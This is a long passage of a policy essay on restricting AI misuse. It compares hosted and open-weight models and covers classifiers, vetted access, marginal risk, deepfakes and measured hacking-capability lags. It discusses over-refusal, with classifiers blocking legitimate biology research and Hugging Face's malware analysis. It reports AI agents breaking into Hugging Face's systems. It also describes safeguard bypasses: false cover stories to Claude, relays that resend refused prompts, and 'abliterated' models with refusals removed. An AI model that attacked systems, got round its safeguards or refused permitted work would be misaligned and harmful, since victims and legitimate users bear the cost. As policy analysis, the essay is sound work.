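Impulse and low skill mattered in most of the successful cases. The quarrels in Zimring's records were mostly sudden, and children have few ways to replace a gun that their parents have locked away. Some misuse of AI is similar. A teenager who would make an abusive image of a classmate if it took two minutes may not bother if it takes a weekend. Hacking for ransom, by contrast, is a business, and the people who do it can wait, practise and spend money. A restriction can stop more novices than ransom hackers, because novices gain the most from a model that supplies skill, but a patient novice can wait for the next model.

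The condition AI models meet least well is having no close substitute. In Chicago, knives were about a fifth as deadly as guns, and British households had no equally accessible replacement for the gas in their kitchens. But someone who can't get the best AI model can usually download one that is slightly worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a withheld model would let a novice succeed in 5% of attempts and the best open one allows 2%. If every novice switches, r is 1 and q is 0.4, so withholding the stronger model prevents 60% of the successes. Once somebody publishes an equally good model, q rises to 1 and the benefit ends. How far open models lag behind the best ones therefore determines how much one developer's restraint achieves and how long the benefit lasts. Restraint achieves more if all the leading developers hold back, or if a model has a dangerous ability that no open model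 approaches.

A developer can keep improving the controls on a hosted model, but nobody can recall published weights. By contrast, gas suppliers could change the gas in their pipes long after the first customers connected, and Australia could buy guns back. A restriction on weights therefore has to come before publication, when there is usually the least evidence of harm.

The gas case also differs from the others in how much ordinary users lost. People could cook just as well with the new gas, so they lost almost nothing. Gun owners lost something, and software users lose information they may need for repairs. With AI the loss can be much larger, because misusers and ordinary users often want the same skill.

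AI also differs in scale. In the gas and gun cases each person acted once or a few times, so turning away nine people in ten prevented about nine-tenths of the acts. One attacker with a capable model can go after thousands of targets, and the people who get around a restriction are probably the most skilled. The number of people a rule stops can therefore overstate the harm it prevents.

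## How hosted AI models screen users, and what publishing the weights removes

A company that hosts its model can intervene when a person opens an account, when a request arrives, when the model answers, and when staff review past activity. It can also close accounts and, as a last resort, withdraw the model. Publishing the weights removes most of these controls and weakens the others. How much protection the public loses depends on how well the controls work. In 2025 and 2026, these controls let some misuse through and blocked a lot of honest work.

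### The path of a request

Anthropic, for example, has described in detail the controls on Claude Fable 5, which it released on 9 June 2026. Users need an account and have to accept terms that, among other things, exclude some countries. Smaller AI systems called classifiers then look for signs of misuse in each request or its answer. If a classifier flags a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competing one, a weaker model answers instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

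A request that passes the classifiers reaches the main model, which Anthropic has trained to decline some tasks. The company also keeps all traffic to its strongest models for 30 days, including that of business customers, so that its staff can look for attacks spread over many requests. When they find a violation, they can close the account. Anthropic closed 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, but that number is a poor measure of dangerous misuse because it covers every kind of breach, including use from countries the company doesn't serve. For a study of hacking, Anthropic could draw on only 832 accounts, which it had banned over about a year from March 2025.

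Models are rarely withdrawn, but Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 three days after its launch. The US government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get past some of the model's safeguards, and on 12 June it ordered Anthropic to deny Fable 5 and its sister model, Mythos 5, to all foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered even the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it switched off both models for everyone.

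Fable 5 came back on 1 July, after the government lifted the order. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own account, blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but flags more harmless programming requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) also says that several weaker models could find the same software flaws, so the bypass had given nobody an unusual ability. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. Whoever was right about the danger, the company could take the model away from every customer almost at once and return it with a repaired safeguard less than three weeks later, even though it couldn't tell which customers were American and which were foreign.

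### Why acting on intent requires control of access

If harm depends on what users intend, the natural policy is to stop people with bad intentions and leave everyone else alone. Courts can punish misusers after the event, if the police find them. A model's provider can stop them beforehand, but only if it can learn something about its users and refuse access on that basis. A provider that doesn't control access can't stop misusers even if it knows exactly who they are. People who rely on the argument from use to prevent harm, and not just to assign blame, therefore need somebody to control access.

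Even a provider with full control finds intent hard to judge, because attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing. Anthropic sorts requests related to hacking into four classes: prohibited uses, such as building ransomware, which help attackers far more than defenders; high-risk dual uses; low-risk dual uses; and benign tasks, such as fixing known flaws. The high-risk class includes the daily work of professional testers, whom companies pay to attack their systems. According to Anthropic, the legitimate cases differ from the harmful ones in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization", which a classifier usually can't learn from the request. For now, Fable 5's classifiers aim to block the whole high-risk class.

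A little probability makes the problem exact. Let the odds be the number of attackers for each defender among the people who might have sent a request. After the provider has read it, the odds are:

odds after = odds before × (chance that an attacker would send it ÷ chance that a defender would send it)

If attackers and defenders are equally likely to send the request, the fraction is 1 and the provider learns nothing from it about the sender's intent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 attackers and 9,900 defenders send the same request. A filter based only on the wording has to block everyone, allow everyone or choose at random. If the provider also asks for proof of employment, which 95% of the defenders and 10% of the attackers can supply, it stops 90 attackers and turns away 495 defenders. The remaining 9,415 users include ten attackers, who presumably have forged papers or real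 jobs in computer security.

Biology requests are no easier to screen, because useful and dangerous research overlap. Anthropic points out in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that making a live vaccine requires growing the germ it protects against, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of research on snake venom. The company says that sophisticated actors exploit this overlap by presenting dangerous work as ordinary research.

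Since a classifier can't separate the two groups cleanly, its designers have to choose which mistake it will make more often. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls these the "safety margin". The margin is larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and the model launched with almost all biology queries blocked. A narrower classifier, introduced on 7 August, cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. Patients can now ask Fable 5 about their laboratory results, but questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model. Anthropic concedes that this makes Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

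### Vetted access

Companies have responded by checking the person as well as the request. Anthropic's Mythos 5, for example, is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted. At launch Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of security teams and companies that maintain critical software, and worked with the US government on adding more members. It also planned to give a small number of life scientists a version that lifted the biology safeguards but kept the hacking ones. Granting access by field makes sense because a vaccine researcher has no professional need to break into computers.

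OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes the two levels of the company's scheme, Daybreak. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the company's general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, without the filters that normally screen requests about hacking. Daybreak Red gives them GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less. OpenAI tested how often each would carry out advanced security requests, including many that an attacker might make.

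| Model and level of access | Share of advanced security requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary users | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, the previous specialised model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

The first two rows differ only slightly. Daybreak Blue removes the filters on OpenAI's servers, yet the model still refused 98% of these requests, so the refusals must have come almost entirely from its training. OpenAI had to train the model further to reduce them.

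Applicants to Daybreak have to prove their identity and sign legal statements about what they will do. OpenAI considers, among other things, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen computer security more widely. It monitors how people use the models and since 1 September has required individual users to log in with a physical security key, which makes a stolen password less useful. Security firms in a related partner programme can use the models on a client's behalf, but OpenAI says they cannot pass that access on to the client.

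These schemes are an improvement because they rely on evidence about a person instead of a guess about each request. They also concentrate risk, because approved users get a more dangerous tool than other users do, and one of them may turn dishonest or have their computer hacked. OpenAI says that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks from the models' own behaviour as well as from misuse, and its agents had attacked Hugging Face a few weeks before it said so. Vetting probably also favours established organisations, since a volunteer who maintains a widely used program at weekends may have no employer to vouch for him.

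Z.ai made this last complaint when it announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Baptista and Chen of Reuters report its view that open-source software developers and small security teams should have advanced tools for defence, and that control should not be left to a few closed providers. Yet Z.ai also set up access tiers and said it would open the model's most sensitive security functions only to verified users.

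### Misuse that got through and work that did not

The controls on hosted models are hard to defeat completely. Anthropic paid outsiders to attack Fable 5's classifiers before launch, and none found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour, in more than 1,000 hours. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, made some progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic thinks ruling out such techniques is probably impossible, and aims to make them so slow and costly that its staff notice first.

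Sometimes a company detects misuse only after the damage has begun. Anthropic's November 2025 report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* attributed the campaign to a group backed by the Chinese state, which had used Claude against about thirty organisations and broken into a few of them. Claude's refusals depended on the stated purpose, and the operators lied about it by posing as employees of a legitimate security company doing defensive tests. Anthropic found the campaign by monitoring its users' activity, then banned the accounts and warned the targets. It could have done none of this if the attackers had run the model on their own machines.

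The biology cases are harder to classify. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, includes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. Singh's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (2026) describes one from May, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for a project to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. The application described the researchers as civilians, but Anthropic connected the work to a military research institute.

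The classifier worked as designed, but the refusal may have achieved little. The scientists were using an intermediary platform that hid their location and automatically sent any prompt Claude rejected to other models with looser safeguards. In the substitution formula, this brought r, the share of blocked people who switch to something else, close to 1. How much the refusal prevented then depended on q, how useful the other models were compared with Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts and helped take down the relays, but the operator came back with new identities.

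In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals and spreads through the air. Classifiers blocked the researcher from using Anthropic's most capable models, so the researcher used weaker ones. The same research could help scientists recognise a natural strain that might start a pandemic.

In one 30-day period, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts that worried it, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. It banned the scientists, although it said publicly that it could not "assert that they intended harm", as CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports. If they were planning weapons, the controls caught them late, and if they were studying how to prevent a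 pandemic, the bans were mistakes. The scientists had dodged Anthropic's regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their research, which is a reason for suspicion, but a researcher in an excluded country might do the same to get work done.

Hugging Face's experience in July 2026 is a clearer example of an honest user being turned away. After OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, its investigators asked leading closed models to help analyze the attackers' programs. CBS News reports that the safeguards on Claude Opus and Fable wrongly flagged this work as an attack and blocked it, and the investigators turned to GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open model. Anthropic lists analyzing malicious software and responding to break-ins as benign tasks that its classifiers are not intended to block. It says any such blocks are probably a side effect of its safety margin, so the investigators seem to have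 been blocked because of the company's deliberate caution. The agents that attacked them were running with reduced safeguards, so for a time the defenders faced tighter restrictions than the attackers.

Other defenders have had similar trouble. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many of them were facing high refusal rates on the leading models. Nobody knows how often providers miss misuse or refuse legitimate users, because providers can count only the misuse they detect, and people who give up after a refusal rarely complain. Most of the published cases come from companies that sell hosted models and gain when people believe that hosting works.

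### The same steps after publication

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) identifies five properties that distinguish open models from closed ones. More people can get open models, and users can customise them more freely and run them on their own equipment. The developer can't take them back and can't easily monitor or moderate their use. Each property changes some part of the process that a request goes through in a hosted model.

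| Control | On a hosted model | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Account | The developer decides who may use the model | Anyone with a copy can use it, whatever the licence says |
| Request filter | Screens every request | Screens requests only where someone chooses to install one |
| Trained refusals | The developer can strengthen them at any time | They stay in the file until a user removes them |
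| Monitoring | The developer can search past activity | The developer sees nothing by default |
| Ban | The developer closes the account | A company that hosts the model can close an account with it, but private copies keep working |
| Withdrawal | The developer switches the model off | The developer can stop distributing it, but existing copies remain |

The weakness in the first row has already occurred in practice. In early 2023 Meta offered its model LLaMA only to approved researchers, and within weeks copies were circulating among people it had never approved. Kapoor and colleagues cite that release as evidence that a developer can hardly enforce such restrictions. Removing the file from a website also doesn't delete existing copies, which users can pass directly to one another.

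Trained refusals are the only control in the table that goes out with the weights, and people can remove them cheaply. Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", the usual word for a model whose refusals someone has removed. That count doesn't measure how people used the models. People also want them for fiction or research, or because they dislike being lectured. Peter Garraghan of Mindgard, a company that sells protection for AI systems, told CBS News that every open-weight model has an abliterated version.

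For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the UK's AISI ran two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, through hacking exercises. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but safeguards barely slowed the testers. AISI concludes that publishing a model with dangerous abilities creates an irreversible risk of misuse, because the developer can no longer detect misuse, repair safeguards or withdraw the model.

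Some monitoring is still possible after a model's weights are published. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish three places where people run an open model: their own computers, general-purpose rented machines, and companies that specialise in hosting models. A specialist host knows which models its customers use, and the developer could arrange with it to watch for misuse. Ordinary customers will often choose a specialist host for convenience, but a would-be misuser has a good reason to use their own computer or a general-purpose rented machine instead.

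The irreversibility of publishing weights matters most when the developer is unsure how dangerous a model is. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, in which case it would cause $10 million of extra damage each month. If the developer hosts the model and notices and fixes the problem within two months, the expected damage is 0.1 × 2 × $10 million, or $2 million. If the weights are public and the danger lasts two years, until newer models have made this one irrelevant, the expected damage is $24 million. The model and its users are the same in both cases, so the twelvefold difference comes entirely from how long the danger lasts. The difference shrinks if someone else publishes an equally capable model, because the first release then adds little harm. The capability lag helps to estimate how soon that might happen.

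A developer who publishes weights also has to consider how other people will modify them. Anyone with enough money can improve a published model, much as Z.ai improved GLM-5.2 to make GLM-5.3, so a safety test on release day can miss abilities that modified versions will have a year later.

The five properties produce the benefits of open models as well as the risks. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to send patients' records to anyone. Kapoor and colleagues mention researchers who simulated human behaviour online, including abusive posts, which most closed models would have suppressed. Scientists who want to repeat an experiment need the model to stay the same, but companies regularly retire hosted models. Fable 5's customers lost access to it for nearly three weeks in June because of a dispute they had no part in. No government order could have taken GLM-5.2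 away from people who already had a copy.

### Hardware, money and skill

Anyone who downloads one of the largest open models still has to own or rent data-centre equipment to run it, but the running cost is a weak barrier to hacking. One AISI exercise simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 computers, which the institute thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. An attempt in which the model processes 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, both closed. AISI estimated that the same number of tokens would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open, at the developers' advertised prices. AISI rented the open models from other suppliers, so actual costs may differ.

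V4-Pro, the cheapest model, was also the weakest. It got less far through the network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older and smaller closed model, and hundreds of cheap failures may be worth nothing to an attacker. Prices are easier to compare on short, separate tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro, about a forty-fifth as much. An attacker who needs only those abilities saves money by choosing the open model, which nobody can ban him from using.

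Skill is a stronger barrier, at least for long attacks. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 for the first 11 of the 32 steps and then stalled, so a person using it would have had to know how to continue. The simulated networks also have no staff watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off alarms, which makes them easier to attack than a well-defended company's. But AISI didn't tune the open models for best performance, and thinks it slightly underestimated what they can do. Anthropic concluded from the accounts it had banned that the ability to coordinate AI systems, rather than technical skill, now separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones. This is plausible, though the sample contains only people whom Anthropic caught.

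For biological weapons, an attacker still needs a laboratory, materials and practical skill, however little the model costs to run.

### Safeguards designed for open weights

A developer that can't control a model after publication has to build the protection into the weights or decide more carefully when to publish them. The most direct approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the training data and trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They then tried, as an attacker would, to teach the models the missing material with up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models withstood over ten times as much of this training as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge afterwards, and they were no worse at unrelated tasks.

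These results are encouraging, but the filtered models could still use dangerous information when a user or a search tool supplied it. They were also far smaller than Kimi K3, and a larger model might infer more of the missing information from the biology it does know. Three hundred million tokens is about a hundred-thousandth of the text on which Z.ai trained GLM-5, so a rich and patient group could train a filtered model on much more, if it could find enough suitable text. Filtering hinders misuse most among people with little money or expertise, who are also the people open models help most.

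Filtering training data is much less suited to preventing hacking. A developer can leave out specialised virology and still have a good general assistant, but finding flaws in software takes much the same skill as writing and repairing it, which many customers pay for. GLM-5.3 gained its skill largely through practice on tasks after its main training, so even if Z.ai had filtered the original text thoroughly, someone else could have given the model similar practice.

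Another approach, tamper resistance, aims to make a finished model hard to alter in harmful ways. A related one, machine unlearning, tries to erase selected knowledge after training. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, reports that researchers have criticised these methods for either weakening useful abilities or failing under determined attack. The paper argues that it is too early to dismiss the methods and calls for more investment in them. No developer has yet shown that such a method holds on a leading model against people who have months to defeat it. If someone does defeat it, a developer that has published the weights can't fix the copies people have already downloaded.

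Modular training would put the dangerous knowledge in a part of the model that the developer can detach. Cloud and colleagues tried this on small models in *Gradient Routing* (2024), steering what a model learned about a chosen subject into one region of the network and then deleting that region. A company that could do this at full scale might publish the main part and keep the detachable part on its own servers for vetted users. This would improve on filtering because one training run would serve both the public and the vetted users. But people could still train the missing knowledge back in, and results from small models don't show whether the knowledge would stay as well separated in a model thousands of times larger.

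Z.ai has promised to reserve the most sensitive functions of GLM-5.3 for verified users. If those functions are in the published weights and only trained refusals guard them, the promise will restrict honest users and few others. If Z.ai left them out of the weights, it can limit who uses them. Baptista and Chen report that critics expected the safeguards to be hard to enforce once people download the model, and Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged it would not be able to control how people modify or use it.

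Z.ai could control when it published the weights, and it held them back for about two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards with selected partners. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, told Reuters that to his knowledge no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Greg Brockman, president of Z.ai's competitor OpenAI, warned three days after the announcement that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

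Delaying a release by two weeks gives partners time to repair some of the flaws that a new model can find. Z.ai says its GLM models have already found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. But two weeks is a short time to repair the software of the world's hospitals and town halls, many of which install updates months late. A delay also changes the final outcome only if the developer is prepared to cancel the release when the tests go badly.

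In 2025 OpenAI postponed its open-weight model gpt-oss to run more safety tests. Its staff trained the model to perform malicious tasks, which was the right thing to test because outsiders were bound to try it. They concluded that the model was not substantially more dangerous than those already available, and published it. Hundreds of versions without refusals followed. Özcan and colleagues accept that the approach seems sensible, but object that OpenAI set the standard itself and that it shifts as other companies release models. Within weeks of the release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

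Özcan and colleagues suggest that developers might in future give the weights of some advanced models only to verified users with approved purposes, a middle course between hosting and publication. The 2023 leak of LLaMA's weights shows the risk. If each recipient had a 0.5% chance a year of leaking the file, through carelessness, theft or malice, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% a year with 20 recipients and over 99% with 1,000. The 0.5% is invented, but for any small risk per recipient, the chance of a leak rises with the number of recipients. A developer can share weights with a few partners whom it watches closely, but each one it adds brings the arrangement closer to publication.

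## How much open release adds to image abuse, hacking and biological risk

A developer who publishes a model's weights gives up most of the controls that hosting provides. How much harm follows depends on what would-be misusers could already do without that model. Kapoor and colleagues propose a method for assessing marginal risk, the extra harm one would expect in advance from open models compared with closed models, older technology or some other baseline.

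### The six steps

A complete assessment under their framework does six things:

1. It names the threat: who would misuse the model, with what resources, and to do what.
2. It describes the existing risk, which is the harm people already do without open models.
3. It describes the existing defences, such as spam filters or criminal law.
4. It gives evidence of what open models add to the risk that remains.
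5. It judges how easily defenders could adapt, perhaps with the help of the same models.
6. It states its assumptions and uncertainties.

The fourth step amounts to a subtraction. Suppose that U people would use an open model for some harmful purpose, that s₁ is their chance of success with it, that s₀ is their chance with the best alternative they have, and that D is the average damage. Then:

marginal harm = U × (s₁ − s₀) × D

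If 5% of a thousand people succeed with the model and 4% would have succeeded without it, the release adds ten of the fifty successes. If none of them would have tried without it, the baseline success rate s₀ is zero and the release adds all fifty.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found that six were incomplete. Four of them, on phishing emails, hacking, disinformation and biological weapons, gave no evidence at the fourth step. The disinformation study showed that AI makes propaganda cheaper to write, but it did not examine the cost of spreading it through convincing accounts, which is probably higher. The biological study did not compare an open model with what anyone can find on the internet, or with a closed model whose safeguards a user has bypassed. Studies of voice-cloning scams and sexual deepfakes gave partial evidence.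 Only a 2023 study of AI-generated child abuse imagery, by Thiel and colleagues, covered all six steps.

A study with a missing step can't show by itself that open models made things worse, though Kapoor and colleagues point out that the omission doesn't make the study wrong. They also admit that their framework doesn't weigh risks against benefits, so it can't settle whether to release a model, and that it can't account for dangers nobody has thought of.

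In early 2024 they applied it to two kinds of misuse, and judged the marginal risk to be low for finding software flaws and considerable for sexual images of people who had not consented. The evidence since then supports their judgement about images, but their judgement about software flaws has become much harder to defend.

### Sexual deepfakes and child abuse imagery

People made fake sexual images long before open AI models existed. Anyone with patience and some skill could make them in Photoshop, and by 2020 a Telegram bot that used an older kind of AI had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. The people who make these images are mostly individuals, or groups on sites such as Reddit and Telegram, who target people they know as well as public figures.

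In August 2022 Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, a model that turns a written description into a picture. Users quickly got round its filter against sexual content. They could also fine-tune it to depict a particular person, and once somebody shares such a version, people with no technical skill can use it. Hardware limits who can run Kimi K3, but many image models run on a laptop or even a phone.

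In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) searched Hugging Face and Civitai, the two main websites for sharing image models, and found almost 35,000 downloadable versions built to depict identifiable people, mostly on Civitai. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022, an average of about 430 times each. The people depicted ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Ninety-six percent of the versions targeted women, and many had descriptions signalling a sexual purpose. Both websites' rules already forbade such material.

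Download counts don't measure the number of images or victims, because some people never use the files they collect while others make thousands of pictures with one. The study also could not count versions that people exchange privately. It is still fairly good evidence on whether people need open models for this kind of abuse. Someone who wants a model tuned to produce a particular woman's likeness needs access to the weights or a service that offers the same capability, and reputable hosted services refuse to offer it.

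Hosting a model prevents this abuse only if the host wants to prevent it. Around the new year of 2026, Grok, the hosted model of Elon Musk's company xAI, produced sexualised pictures of real women at the request of users on the social network X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in eleven days. Some misusers evidently had a hosted alternative for a while, so some images made with open models would have been made anyway. xAI then restricted the feature, but nobody can restrict open models already on millions of computers. Websites can stop distributing new versions, and Kapoor and colleagues consider this feasible and justified.

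The case that open release adds a lot of harm is stronger still for child abuse imagery. Someone who asks a hosted service for it risks being reported to the police, but no one else has a record of what he makes with a model on his own computer. Thiel and colleagues found in 2023 that less than 1% of the material on forums for sharing such imagery was photorealistic and computer-generated, and that most of this share came from versions of Stable Diffusion. They also noted that offenders can make new pictures of children who were abused years ago, and that investigators looking for children in present danger have to sort through a growing number of convincing fakes.

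The share has probably grown a great deal. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and has it taken down, identified 3,440 AI-generated videos of it in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. These counts depend on where the charity's analysts look and what the public reports to them, and they don't separate open generators from hosted ones. Good video generators were also new. Still, better searching alone can't plausibly explain so large a rise, and it is hard to explain by a sudden growth in the number of people who want such videos. It looks as if people who already wanted them gained a way to make them.

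Judging by these figures, the effect of a release also depends on which open models people already have. Stable Diffusion is already on so many computers that another open image generator of similar quality would add little harm, but the first open generator to make convincing video may add a great deal.

### Measuring the capability lag in hacking

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk for hacking to be low for two main reasons. Attackers already had free automated tools for finding flaws, and Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that anyone had successfully used an open model for hacking. As their sixth step requires, they stated their assumptions, including that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. By 2026 models had become far more capable, so an answer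 now has to start from what an attacker would use without the latest open model, such as an older open model, a hosted model that the attacker deceives, or the attacker's own skill.

The capability lag measures the first two alternatives indirectly. AISI estimates it by finding the closed model that scores about the same as a given open one and counting the months between their releases. It gave each model 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. Eighteen of the tasks were for people with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and eight normally demand more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

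On long simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model a little less than seven months older. This result sets the upper end of AISI's headline range, a lag of 4 to 7 months. In AISI's internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months. The headline range is for the best open model, and others are further behind. V4-Pro, for example, lagged by more than seven months on the long attacks.

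AISI treats the long exercises as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and because an attack might stall from poor planning as much as from poor hacking. It also warns that the figures apply only to hacking and cannot be used to predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. If the leading models improve suddenly, the difference in ability can grow even if the lag in months stays the same.

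That was roughly the situation in June. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's counterpart of AISI, found the model's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, which again implies a lag of about four months. But the gap in ability was wide on ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web programs and awards points for each stage it reaches towards a working attack. GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the points, compared with 38% for Claude Opus 4.8, 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 about level with the leading American models at investigating incidents and finding flaws, at roughly half the running cost. The results may differ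 because finding a flaw is usually easier than building an attack on it.

### Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3

Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in late August. A month later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) presented Anthropic's tests of the model and concluded that it had caught up with Mythos Preview. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected defenders in April because it could build complete cyberattacks without help, and the company expected other models to catch up.

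Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports results from three hacking tests. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. The difference could easily be chance. On 100 of Anthropic's own harder tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 failed every time. In the third test, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 combined two known flaws into a working attack in eight hours, for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices and with 20 minutes of a person's attention. Anthropic's researchers set up that test, so it is weaker evidence of what a beginner could do.

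Anthropic also reported that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts but failed against Claude. It concluded that the model's release significantly increases what malicious actors can do, but that defenders can benefit too.

Anthropic would gain commercially if governments or customers became wary of open models. *when guardrails go wrong*, an essay that Ng's company DeepLearning.AI published before Anthropic's report, accuses the makers of closed models of lobbying harder to hold back open competitors, and argues that openness ultimately makes the technology safer. Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason to look for other people's measurements, and there are several.

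The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 complex simulated attacks at least once, the best result it has recorded for an open model, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks. In a different set of tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10. The same article reports that CAISI's parent agency puts GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American systems. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer lag using a combined index from the research group Epoch AI.

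| Who measured | Open model | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Models released January to September 2025 | Internal hacking tests | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Several hacking tests combined | About 4 months |
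| CAISI's parent agency, in The Straits Times | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's hacking index | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates differ on whether the gap is still closing, but in all of them the best open model of 2026 is at most seven months behind. Anthropic's claim about ability therefore has independent support. Its claim about harm is harder to check, because these tests measure how much a model can help someone who wants to attack, not how many people will attack.

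### Attacks on record

Few public reports connect a real attack to an open model. Axios reported in August that researchers at the company Dream had found "open-source AI agents" in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. An open-source agent is a program that directs a model, which may be open or closed, so it is uncertain whether this attack used an open model. The best-documented cases, the espionage campaign that used Claude in 2025 and the break-in at Hugging Face, involve closed models.

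Attackers may use open models without it showing up in public reports. A company that hosts a model can see misuse and may publish what it finds, while nobody sees what happens on a private copy. Suppose criminals run 100 attacks with hosted models and 100 with open ones. If providers detect 30 of the first group and investigators identify the model in 2 of the second, the public record will show fifteen times as many attacks with hosted models.

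Some attacks with open models would have happened anyway. Skilled groups have other tools, and the group that deceived Claude shows that they can use hosted models too. Open release has a larger effect if Saxe is right that fear of exposure held some attackers back.

In early autumn, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects AI, argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if someone had released Mythos openly in April. He reasoned that GLM-5.3 had reached the same threshold and its weights had been public for more than a month, yet there was little public evidence that much had changed. He expected more security incidents, but as an acceleration rather than a sudden change in kind. He also pointed out that the warnings of disaster were predictions that events could prove wrong.

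Lambert soon became less confident. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), written at the end of October, describes a burst of newly disclosed critical flaws in widely used software, which people had begun to call "Black October". He largely stands by his argument but says he is nervous about it and isn't a security expert. We would expect a surge of disclosures if attackers had a powerful new tool, but also if defenders had one and were reporting what it found. A quiet month is weak evidence of safety, because criminals need time to adopt a new tool and victims may not discover a break-in for months.

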